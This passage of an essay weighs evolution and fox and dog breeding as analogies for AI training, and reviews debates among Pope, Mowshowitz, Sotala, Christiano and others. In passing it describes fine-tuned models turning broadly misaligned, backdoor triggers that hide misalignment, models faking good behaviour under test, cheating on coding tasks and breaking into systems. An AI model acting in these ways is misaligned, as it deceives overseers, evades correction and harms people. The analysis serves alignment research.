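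Selection has an advantage over developers because a disposition that reduces the number of descendants becomes rarer whether or not anyone has identified the problem. Developers can correct only what their tests or users reveal, so for a fault that nobody detects, *c* is zero however quickly they can retrain. Detection may also be getting harder. Another METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that measuring the abilities that matter for AI research is becoming more difficult. Testing what models are trying to do may be even harder than measuring those abilities.

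AI training therefore has a counterpart to this cause whenever abilities advance faster than testing. It is weaker than the cause in human evolution, because developers control the pace of both abilities and testing. But each company has a commercial reason to keep up with its rivals, so a limit on pace that only one company observed might not last.

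## A selector with a purpose: tame foxes and dogs

Nobody chose what natural selection would favour in people or could intervene when people began to have smaller families. Animal breeders, by contrast, decide which trait to select for, control the surroundings and can stop breeding from animals that turn out badly. But they can shape an animal's mind only through its genes, so the genome bottleneck still applies, and the animal still learns from its own experience. Breeding is therefore a good test of whether those two drivers alone make an animal want something other than what it was selected for.

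### The Siberian foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Novosibirsk, Siberia. He started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Lyudmila Trut, who led the work after Belyaev's death, describes its first forty years in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). She reports that the researchers selected only for tameness.

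When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The pup took this test once in a cage and once in an enclosure, where it could approach either the person or another pup. The researchers repeated the test every month until the pup was six or seven months old, then put it in one of these classes:

- Class III foxes fled from people or bit when handled.
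- Class II foxes let people handle them but showed no friendliness.
- Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined.
- Class IE foxes, the "domesticated elite", whimpered for attention and licked people like dogs.

The researchers added the elite class in the sixth generation because some foxes had become friendlier than the existing classes allowed for. The figures for the sixth and seventh generations come from Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* and Undark's *How to Tame a Fox and Build a Dog*, and the rest come from Trut's 1999 article.

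| Generation | Share of foxes in the elite class |
|---|---|
| 6th | 2% |
| 7th | about 10% |
| 10th | 18% |
| 20th | 35% |
| 30th to 35th | 70–80% |

Selection was strict, and in the later years typically no more than 4% or 5% of males and about 20% of females had offspring. The researchers did not train the foxes, and most lived in cages with only brief human contact. To separate the effects of genes and upbringing, the team transplanted embryos and swapped newborn pups between mothers. They estimated that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how defensively farm foxes reacted to people.

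The breeder's equation gives a rough idea of how fast such selection could work. If tameness follows a bell curve, the tamest 5% of males are on average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the tamest 20% of females about 1.4. Pups inherit equally from both parents, so *S* is about 1.7:

*R* = 0.35 × 1.7 ≈ 0.6 standard deviations per generation

The real response was probably slower, since strong selection uses up some of the variation. Even so, at this rate a breeder could shift tameness as far in two generations as natural selection shifted the variants for human body fat in ten thousand years.

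Trut's team compared the tame foxes with farm foxes not selected for tameness. Ordinary pups began to show fear at six weeks, and tame pups at nine weeks or later. After 12 generations, the tame foxes had slightly more than half the comparison group's level of corticosteroids, hormones released under stress. By the 28th to 30th generation, the level had halved again. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes a small comparison of the tame foxes with ordinary Finnish farm foxes. Crosses between the two were intermediate in both tameness and stress. One would expect this pattern if the difference were largely genetic.

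Selecting foxes by their test scores seems to have produced a real liking for people. Because the test involved food, it could have favoured foxes that were merely hungry or bold, but the elite foxes whimpered for attention itself, and in groups they snarled at one another while competing for it. According to Trut, a few that researchers raised at home became as devoted as dogs.

### Where the foxes came from

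*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces Belyaev's foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where breeders had kept foxes since the 1880s. Popular accounts often say instead that Belyaev turned wild foxes into pets in ten generations. The Canadian breeders selected for fur colour, and experts at the time also thought that docile foxes had more young. A 1922 photograph shows Leo Frank, a fur-trade promoter, holding a fox in his arms. In 1928 Frank supplied 65 pairs to start fur farming in the Soviet Union.

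Trut had already written that the founders came from farms and were tamer than wild foxes. Lord and colleagues' history still matters because it means Belyaev strengthened a disposition some of his foxes already had. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* reaches the same conclusion from how quickly the foxes changed. When Belyaev tried to breed wild river otters, few reproduced in captivity, and the experiment ended.

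The criticism does not weaken the comparison with the unselected foxes, which had the same farm ancestry. Both populations were small, so chance could explain some differences between them, but it is a poor explanation for tameness that kept rising for thirty generations. The institute also bred a separate line for aggression, and those foxes became hostile to people.

### Dogs

Dogs have lived with people for thousands of years, in far more varied surroundings than a fur farm, and most are friendly in nearly all of them. This friendliness may have begun partly without any plan, if the wolves that feared people least got the most food around human camps. People later bred dogs for particular jobs. Lord and colleagues give the example of livestock-guarding dogs, which breeders produced by starting with dogs that already guarded livestock without killing it. In one study, selecting for nervousness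 changed dogs' behaviour within three generations.

An essay published by Human Progress argues that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness, and that most dogs are gentle because breeders have ruthlessly selected against aggression. But the result depends on what the breeder wants, since breeders also produced fighting dogs and the institute's hostile foxes.

Even dogs from gentle breeds can turn out unfriendly. Trut explains that puppies form their first bonds with people before they start to fear unfamiliar things, at 8 to 12 weeks old. A puppy that meets no people before then may fear them for life, and a frightened dog may bite. A dog that adores its owner can also be dangerous to visiting strangers, because breeders and owners have often wanted loyalty to one household more than friendliness to everyone.

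A dog can love its owner without wanting what is good for the owner. It wants company, food and play, and if it could arrange the owner's life, it might never let the owner leave the house. This does little harm because people make the important decisions. Dogs are therefore encouraging evidence that breeding can produce affection, but weak evidence that affection would safely guide a more powerful animal.

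### Which drivers remain

The foxes became friendly even though that trait had to pass through the genome bottleneck. Genes can evidently give an animal a strong and fairly specific motive when it can perceive the thing it is supposed to care about, as a fox can see and smell a person.

The foxes also still learned during their lives, and breeding seems to have worked partly through that learning. Tame pups have at least three more weeks than ordinary pups to get used to people before they become fearful. The farm gave the foxes little chance to learn anything else, so learning did not make them differ from what the breeders wanted.

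The other drivers played little part. The foxes' surroundings stayed much the same, and pups left their mothers by the age of two months, which limited what they could learn from them. Selection could also make large changes within a few decades because the breeders let so few foxes reproduce.

Like people, the tame foxes do not have inclusive fitness as a goal. Friendliness gets a fox descendants on this farm, but a fox that licks a researcher's hand does not know that. What the foxes want still matches what Belyaev wanted, because he selected for a disposition rather than for the number of descendants.

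So the genome bottleneck and lifetime learning are not enough to make an animal's motives differ from its selector's aim. In people, the target of selection also contributed, because our ancestors could leave gene copies by wanting other things. A breeder who wants friendly foxes is selecting for something much closer to the animal's own motives.

### Is AI training a kind of breeding?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers natural selection a weak analogy for AI training, mainly because people can deliberately shape the training. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, proposes animal breeding as a better one. Training also differs from breeding in ways that mostly give developers more control:

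| | Natural selection | Breeding | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Leaving more gene copies | Whatever the breeder prefers | A loss or reward that developers choose |
| Surroundings | Whatever the organism meets | Mostly under the breeder's control | Data and tasks that developers choose |
| How a mind changes | Genes mutate and mix, and some animals reproduce more | The same, but the breeder chooses the parents | Gradient descent adjusts every parameter |
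| Response to a fault | None unless it affects reproduction | Stop breeding from the animal | Change the data or reward and train again |

A breeder who dislikes one habit in an otherwise excellent fox has to accept or reject the whole animal, then wait for the next litter. Developers can use gradient descent to train against a habit in the model that has it. They can also train on situations where the intended goal and a likely proxy lead to different actions, as when researchers moved the coin in CoinRun. Training on text also gives language models the ability to speak English, which nobody could breed into a dog.

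Tameness may also be an easier target than a full set of human values. Training an AI to accept correction is more like breeding a docile animal than breeding one that cares about a precise and complicated goal.

Christiano imagines people breeding humans to be friendly and "corrigible", meaning willing to let others correct them. He thinks this would quite likely produce people who are friendly and corrigible across the range of behaviour we see today. He thinks the process would plausibly break down only "at a level very far beyond current human abilities" if the smartest of the friendly people carefully ran each stage. The equivalent for AI would be to increase abilities gradually and use trusted models to help check their successors.

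This is a judgement about a thought experiment, and Christiano calls the conclusion tentative. The foxes support the first half of the conclusion, since selection using a simple test was enough to make most of them friendly. They provide no evidence for or against the second half, because the experimenters never selected for intelligence and were always far more intelligent than the foxes.

Yudkowsky praised Christiano's post as a whole. In 2025, a reader looked for an answer to the breeding argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book and in the online material for its chapter on evolution, but found none. A MIRI employee then offered an answer, stressing that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had reviewed it.

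The employee gave the example of the tiger, whose prey cannot easily tell orange from green, so selection for camouflage left it a colour that is conspicuous to people. Similarly, developers can shape an AI only in the respects that they test, and may not notice how it changes in others. Breeders start from a familiar animal whose body and mind vary within known limits, yet they have still produced pugs that struggle to breathe. AIs are less familiar and could vary in more ways.

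The reader replied that this underestimates training. Many different networks could pass the same tests, but training tends to find simple solutions that fit the data rather than picking among the networks at random, and developers can supply billions of examples. The reader agreed that alignment is hard, but thought the hard part was choosing the right data. The two positions are close on that point, because if an AI goes wrong in a way that nobody tested for, the data has a gap there too.

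Another objection is that nothing in breeding corresponds to an AI gaining great power. An assistant that answers questions has few ways to get what it wants without people's cooperation, while a much more capable AI might have many. Developers cannot fully test in advance how an AI would handle that change. If they give it only a little power, the test gives little evidence of what it would do with more, and a capable AI may recognize a staged opportunity as a test.

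This objection seems stronger to me than the one about tigers, because it applies even if developers test every trait they can think of. A fox cannot work out that an experimenter is scoring it and pretend to be tame until it has bred. A model that understands its training might do something like this. Breeding is the better analogy for how much developers can influence an AI, but it doesn't cover this possibility.

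### Traits that nobody selected

Belyaev mainly wanted to know whether selecting for tameness would change other traits. From the eighth to tenth generations, Trut's team saw foxes with white patches, then some with floppy ears and curled tails. Many domestic animals have such features, which biologists call the domestication syndrome. Belyaev proposed that genes affecting fear also regulate hormones and early development, so selecting for calmer foxes could alter their bodies too.

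Lord and colleagues collected figures for how common these traits were:

| Trait | Foxes selected for tameness | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

They argue that a trait belongs to the syndrome only if it appears or spreads when selection for tameness begins, is more common in the selected population, and is more common in the tamer individuals within that population. They found that the evidence did not meet all three conditions for any species, including the fox. White patches and floppy ears already existed among foxes on Prince Edward Island, where breeders had deliberately selected for unusual coats. Chance could also explain a difference as large as 12% against 1% in populations this small.

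Trut reported shorter, wider snouts in the tame foxes, but *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* found that farm foxes in general differed more from wild foxes than the tame line did from the unselected one. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a reply to Lord and colleagues, accepts some of their points about the foxes' origins but argues that their conditions are too restrictive. The conditions are strict, but without the third it is hard to tell whether a trait is a side effect of tameness or just happened to be inherited from the foxes' ancestors.

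A longer breeding season is more plausibly connected to tameness. About 16% of the selected foxes had a longer season, although no pups from matings outside the normal season survived. Stress suppresses reproduction in captivity, and calmer foxes bred earlier in the year. Foxes that became more fearful with age no longer bred early. Less fear could therefore account for both tameness and the longer season.

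Narrow training can also have unexpected effects on language models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. The trained model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, for instance by saying that AIs should enslave humans and by giving dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with almost none of the original model's. The rate was much lower on a wider set.

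In another version, the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The assistant's code was the same, but the broader misbehaviour did not appear. Without that context, the model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people unsafe code. Anthropic's later work on cheating in programming tasks fits this explanation, since telling the model that cheating was acceptable also limited how far the misbehaviour spread.

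This is better evidence of a side effect than the foxes' white patches, because Betley and colleagues trained copies of a single model on different data, so ancestry cannot explain the difference between them. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later found a pattern of activity inside such models that they linked to a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made a model misbehave more, and weakening it made the model behave better. This comes close to meeting the third condition Lord and colleagues set for foxes, that the selected trait and the side effect be linked within individuals.

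Side effects can be easier to reverse in models than in animals. Wang and colleagues largely restored good behaviour with a few hundred examples of good answers, while a breeder might need many generations to remove an unwanted trait. But developers have to notice the fault first. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a request contained a trigger. The model gave misaligned answers to other questions when they included the trigger and seemed normal otherwise, so testers who did not know about the trigger would probably have judged it safe.

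## Whether different causes defeat the comparison

AI training has no genome, and developers can correct a model partway through training, whereas natural selection could not correct a person's behavior during their lifetime. Pope concludes from such differences that human evolution is no evidence about AI. Others think a precedent can be informative even when its causes differ.

### Pope's argument

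Pope makes the argument mainly about the sharp left turn, Soares's prediction that an AI's abilities will outrun its good behaviour. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. We understand the mechanism that produced the outcome in humans.
2. That mechanism is absent from AI development.
3. Therefore, human evolution gives no reason to expect the same outcome in AI, and we should not use it even as an illustration.

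Pope reasons the same way about goals. He thinks people's lack of interest in inclusive fitness was easy to predict, because selection worked only through an outer loop and people learned what to want in an inner one. Developers train the AI itself, so he sees no reason to expect an equally large gap between what it is trained for and what it wants.

He illustrates the argument with cars. Suppose engineers worry that their new cars will explode, because cars from an earlier manufacturer, EVO-Inc., sometimes did. They then learn that insane space clowns ran EVO-Inc. and used landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers can avoid that problem by not using landmines. They still have to stop fuel tanks from catching fire in a crash, but EVO-Inc.'s crash data would only mislead them. For example, they might put armour between the driver and the wheels, which does nothing about the fuel tank.

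Pope lists three things a developer would have to do to get a sharp left turn in the way humans did:

- Deliberately create an obvious inner learner whose reward function leaves out what the developer wants.
- Give this learner billions of times more optimization power than the outer process has.
- Let it run without supervising it or intervening.

Evolution met all three conditions. The brain's reward function does not refer to inclusive fitness, brains learn far faster than selection changes genes, and selection does not intervene when someone learns to want the wrong things. Pope thinks no sane developer would copy this arrangement, even one who cared only about making AI more capable. One experimental method used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer loop, but later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's computation.

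Since then, developers have built models that reason at length before they answer, and one reader asked whether these nearly meet Pope's conditions. Another replied that developers can reward or penalize the reasoning, while natural selection could not act on a person's thoughts. The model also keeps what it has learned about human values from one problem to the next. Rewarding or penalizing the reasoning helps only if developers can tell good reasoning from bad.

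### Mowshowitz's reply

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) objects in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* that Pope's standard would rule out most reasoning from precedent. Under that standard, a historian who understood exactly why one bank failed could not use that failure to warn another bank that would fail in a slightly different way.

Mowshowitz also finds the three conditions too demanding. An inner learner that arose by accident would be just as dangerous as one built on purpose. It would need to be better than the outer process at the things that matter, but not by a factor of billions. Supervision could also be present and still fail. For example, selection has always acted on human culture, since religious orders whose members have no children limit their own size. But it has not kept culture aligned with fitness, and it has done worse as culture has sped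 up.

Pope replies under Mowshowitz's post that most pairs of facts support no inference from one to the other. For example, the pattern of dust on his pillow is no guide to North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. Evolution and AI training do share some causes, but Pope argues that these play different roles in each. If learners simply do what their training rewards, that would be good news for AI, but it would also mean that modern people behave very differently from their ancestors, because they learned in different surroundings. The change in human behaviour is therefore no evidence against well-behaved AI. Pope adds that his three conditions describe only how to repeat the human sharp left turn, and that an AI could go wrong in other ways.

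Both positions can be expressed as probabilities. Suppose we begin with a 20% belief that some general cause pulls minds away from whatever a training process favours, and that this cause would certainly have produced the human outcome. How much we learn from humans then depends on how likely the same outcome was without the general cause:

| Chance of the human outcome without a general cause | Belief in a general cause after observing humans |
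|---|---|
| 5% | 83% |
| 81% | 24% |
| 100% | 20% |

The first row is close to Soares's view and the last to Pope's. The middle row describes someone who is 80% sure of Pope's explanation and otherwise agrees with Soares, which gives 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 5% = 81%. The numbers are illustrative, but Pope needs to be nearly certain of the first premise to conclude that humans are no evidence at all. Kulveit's doubts about the role of culture make such certainty hard to justify for the sharp left turn. Still, a reader who finds Pope's explanation fairly convincing should change their mind only slightly because of the human example.

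Mowshowitz argues that if people had turned out to pursue genetic fitness consciously, and civilization had developed gradually over millions of years, we would surely feel better about AI. The actual outcome should therefore make us feel at least a little worse. This is correct as a rule of probability, but the effect may be tiny. Suppose there was a 1% chance of finding that people pursue fitness, and that this finding would have raised our confidence in safe AI from 50% to 90%. Finding that they do not lowers our confidence only to 49.6%. Pope considers the world Mowshowitz imagines close to impossible, which would make the effect smaller still.

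Mowshowitz later accepted that the human outcome would not be evidence if it was bound to happen, and that discussing the mechanisms directly would then be better. He thinks people cite evolution because most of them do not find those mechanisms obvious until they see an example.

Even if both of Pope's premises are true, AI could still be unsafe, because a different cause can produce the same kind of failure. The CoinRun network had no genome and no culture, and it still ran past the coin. But then our reason for expecting such failures in AI is the CoinRun experiment, and the human case adds little.

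### How far goals come apart

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* and the discussion below it, Kaj Sotala (2023) separates two claims that people draw from evolution. On the weak version, a behaviour need not keep serving the purpose for which a process favoured it, so an AI trained to pursue a goal may stop serving that goal if circumstances change enough. On the strong version, the human example gives us good reason to expect the AI to depart so far from the goal that its behaviour becomes practically unrecognizable. Sotala accepts the weak version and rejects the strong one.

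The weak version requires only one cause that can make a proxy diverge from what the process favoured. Changed surroundings were enough for the mayflies, and learning from an imperfect reward function would also be enough. Showing that AI training lacks the genome bottleneck, or has no close counterpart to culture, therefore does not refute the weak version.

In the strong version of the comparison, an AI's goals end up as far from their target as human goals are from inclusive fitness. That would require AI counterparts to the causes that made the human gap large, or other causes with equally large effects. For behaviour, the human causes include culture and the speed of change, since French births fell much faster than selection could respond. For motive, they include the limits on what genes can specify and our ancestors' poor understanding of what led to descendants. The gap would also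 have to lead to disaster, which has not happened to human genes so far.

Sotala thinks the strong version also requires that selection in people consistently favoured a single thing and that modern people pursue something new, and he doubts both claims. In a 2022 study he cites, 78% of people had or wanted children. People who choose to remain childless are mostly following other old desires. He adds that selection gave people many competing desires, whereas developers could train an AI towards one aim from the start, so it might keep to that aim more reliably than people do. Current practice is less reassuring, because developers train language models on several things at once, including predicting text and passing automatic tests.

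One commenter replied that the weak version is already enough for a catastrophe. For example, an AI might want to make tiny metal squiggles, a desire unrelated to people's welfare, and please people only because they can switch it off. Once they no longer can, the same desire would lead it to kill them.

The commenter also gave the human example of eradicating smallpox. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, and the methods that people eventually used were unlike anything their ancestors had done. Their motives were old ones, such as fear of death and concern for others. Sotala answered that people in the distant past would have understood those motives and might have celebrated the doctors as heroes. If an AI's behaviour changed in that way, we would probably still approve of it.

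Sotala's answer works for smallpox but not for the squiggles, because the doctors had cared about people all along. Both examples depend on what the agent wanted before its situation changed. We cannot tell from the fact that people do not pursue fitness whether a particular AI is more like the doctors or the squiggle-maker.

### Many ways to earn the same score

A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) gives a version of the argument that does not mention evolution. We can train a large network to achieve a low loss without knowing how it does so, and so we cannot say much about what it will do in new situations until we have studied it further.

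A network with two parameters shows the problem. Suppose it receives one signal for a coin and one for an end wall, each equal to 1 when the object is present and 0 when it is not. It multiplies the coin signal by *a* and the wall signal by *b*, then adds the results. In training the two objects always appear together, and the correct output is 3. Any *a* and *b* that add up to 3 therefore give a loss of zero. Gradient descent changes both by the same amount, so where they end up depends on where they started:

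| Starting values of *a* and *b* | Values after training | Output for coin and wall | Output for coin alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 and 0 | 2.5 and 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.5 and 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 |

All three networks have perfect scores, but the first two respond much more strongly to a coin by itself than the third does. If we added a training example with a coin, no wall and a correct output of 3, only *a* = 3 and *b* = 0 would fit both examples. For a network with billions of parameters, however, nobody can list everything that happened to occur together in training.

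In *The Standard Analogy* (Davis, 2024), two invented characters argue about how serious this is. Simplicia, the optimist, bases her case partly on training's bias towards simple solutions. She also thinks training constrains a network far more than natural selection constrained people, because training specifies the right output for billions of inputs, while selection responded only to which genes spread.

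Doomimir, the pessimist, agrees that some training carries over reliably. The shortest program that gets a type of arithmetic right for all numbers up to a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) would probably work for larger numbers too. But Doomimir attributes this to the nature of arithmetic and of searching for short programs, and says it doesn't show that a model trained to seem helpful will be helpful. Ancestral humans would also have seemed to be good at maximizing their fitness. Simplicia replies that observers could have predicted even then that people with technology would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than gene frequencies.

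The characters also disagree about how precise an AI's goals need to be. Doomimir supposes that a future in which people could survive requires 100 bits of precision, which would mean hitting a target that covers about one in 10^30 of the possibilities. He compares current training to recovering Shakespeare's lost plays with a program that imitates the surviving ones. Simplicia wonders how much it would matter if the reconstruction were only a good approximation.

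The argument from training scores is sound, and it does not depend on why people have few children. It shows that good scores do not prove a model has good goals, but it does not show that bad goals are likely. Estimating that likelihood requires evidence about which solutions gradient descent tends to find, and experiments on networks can provide that evidence much more directly than human history can.

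### Direct evidence from AI systems

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares the evolution analogy to a statistic about wars. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, so that is a reasonable first guess about the next one. But using that statistic to estimate casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine would be absurd, because even poor evidence about that war is a much better guide. Similarly, the analogy may have been a reasonable guide to AI in 2005, but researchers can now study how trained systems behave in new situations.

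Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, agree, and think the direct evidence is mostly reassuring. They run the AI company Mechanize, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They argue that millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never appeared in training, yet rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, OpenAI's models became much better at following instructions because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Barnett and colleagues also think childhood is a better comparison than evolution. For example, a person raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

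Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of its goals, because its developers trained it until it acted friendly, and many different goals could produce that behaviour. Barnett and colleagues object that any good behaviour could be dismissed this way. In their example, a coworker who brings homemade biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without some specific sign of it. They call Yudkowsky and Soares's theory unfalsifiable because it seems to fit whatever AIs do.

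The comparison with a colleague is less reassuring than it looks. We know a lot about why people share food, partly because we are people ourselves, and nobody has spent months adjusting the colleague's brain to produce that behaviour, as happens when an AI is trained. But Barnett and colleagues are right that if friendly and unfriendly goals predict the same behaviour, that behaviour does not support a belief in unfriendly goals either, so such a belief needs other evidence.

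Yudkowsky and Soares see evidence of alien drives in models that cheated on programming tasks and models that chose to let a person die in a test scenario. Barnett and colleagues answer that cheating and self-preservation are very human, and that such behaviour is rare. Both may be partly right, since models learn from human writing. But a human-like motive may not be safe in a powerful AI.

Barnett and colleagues also think the lack of a genome bottleneck in AI training gives developers closer control. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that AI training lacks this bottleneck, but think this makes human-like kindness less likely in AI. They argue that our ancestors needed to look like good friends, and the simplest way for a small genome to achieve this was to make them good friends. Genes could not hold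 a complete guide to when lying is safe, so selection sometimes produced people who cared about honesty itself. A large network has room for a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so it can learn to imitate a friend without being one, just as it can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk.

If this is right, the lack of a driver could make an AI's goals worse. But it is a claim about what gradient descent tends to learn, and experiments have found broad effects as well as narrow ones. Training on insecure code changed models' behaviour well beyond the training material, and so did training on Claude's constitution. These results suggest that networks learn more than separate patterns, though they don't prove that a model can be a true friend.

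The best reply to Barnett and colleagues comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who point out that developers can test an AI only before it is powerful enough to resist them, and that whatever they have done has to work afterwards, on the first try. Barnett and colleagues think there will be many stages in between. They give the example of Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and argue that AIs with similar power would give developers a chance to notice and correct problems. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to captive dragons, which doom their owners whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly. Intermediate stages help developers only if faults become visible during them, and an AI that understood its position might behave well until it was powerful enough to resist correction.

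There is no direct evidence yet about a future AI with that much power, so we have to rely on some kind of precedent. Earlier AI systems are much closer precedents than human evolution, but their record since Barnett and colleagues wrote is mixed. When Claude models broke into real systems in 2026, Anthropic judged them reckless but found no attempt to hide what they had done. That is more serious than the record Barnett and colleagues described, but very different from a secret plan to kill everyone.
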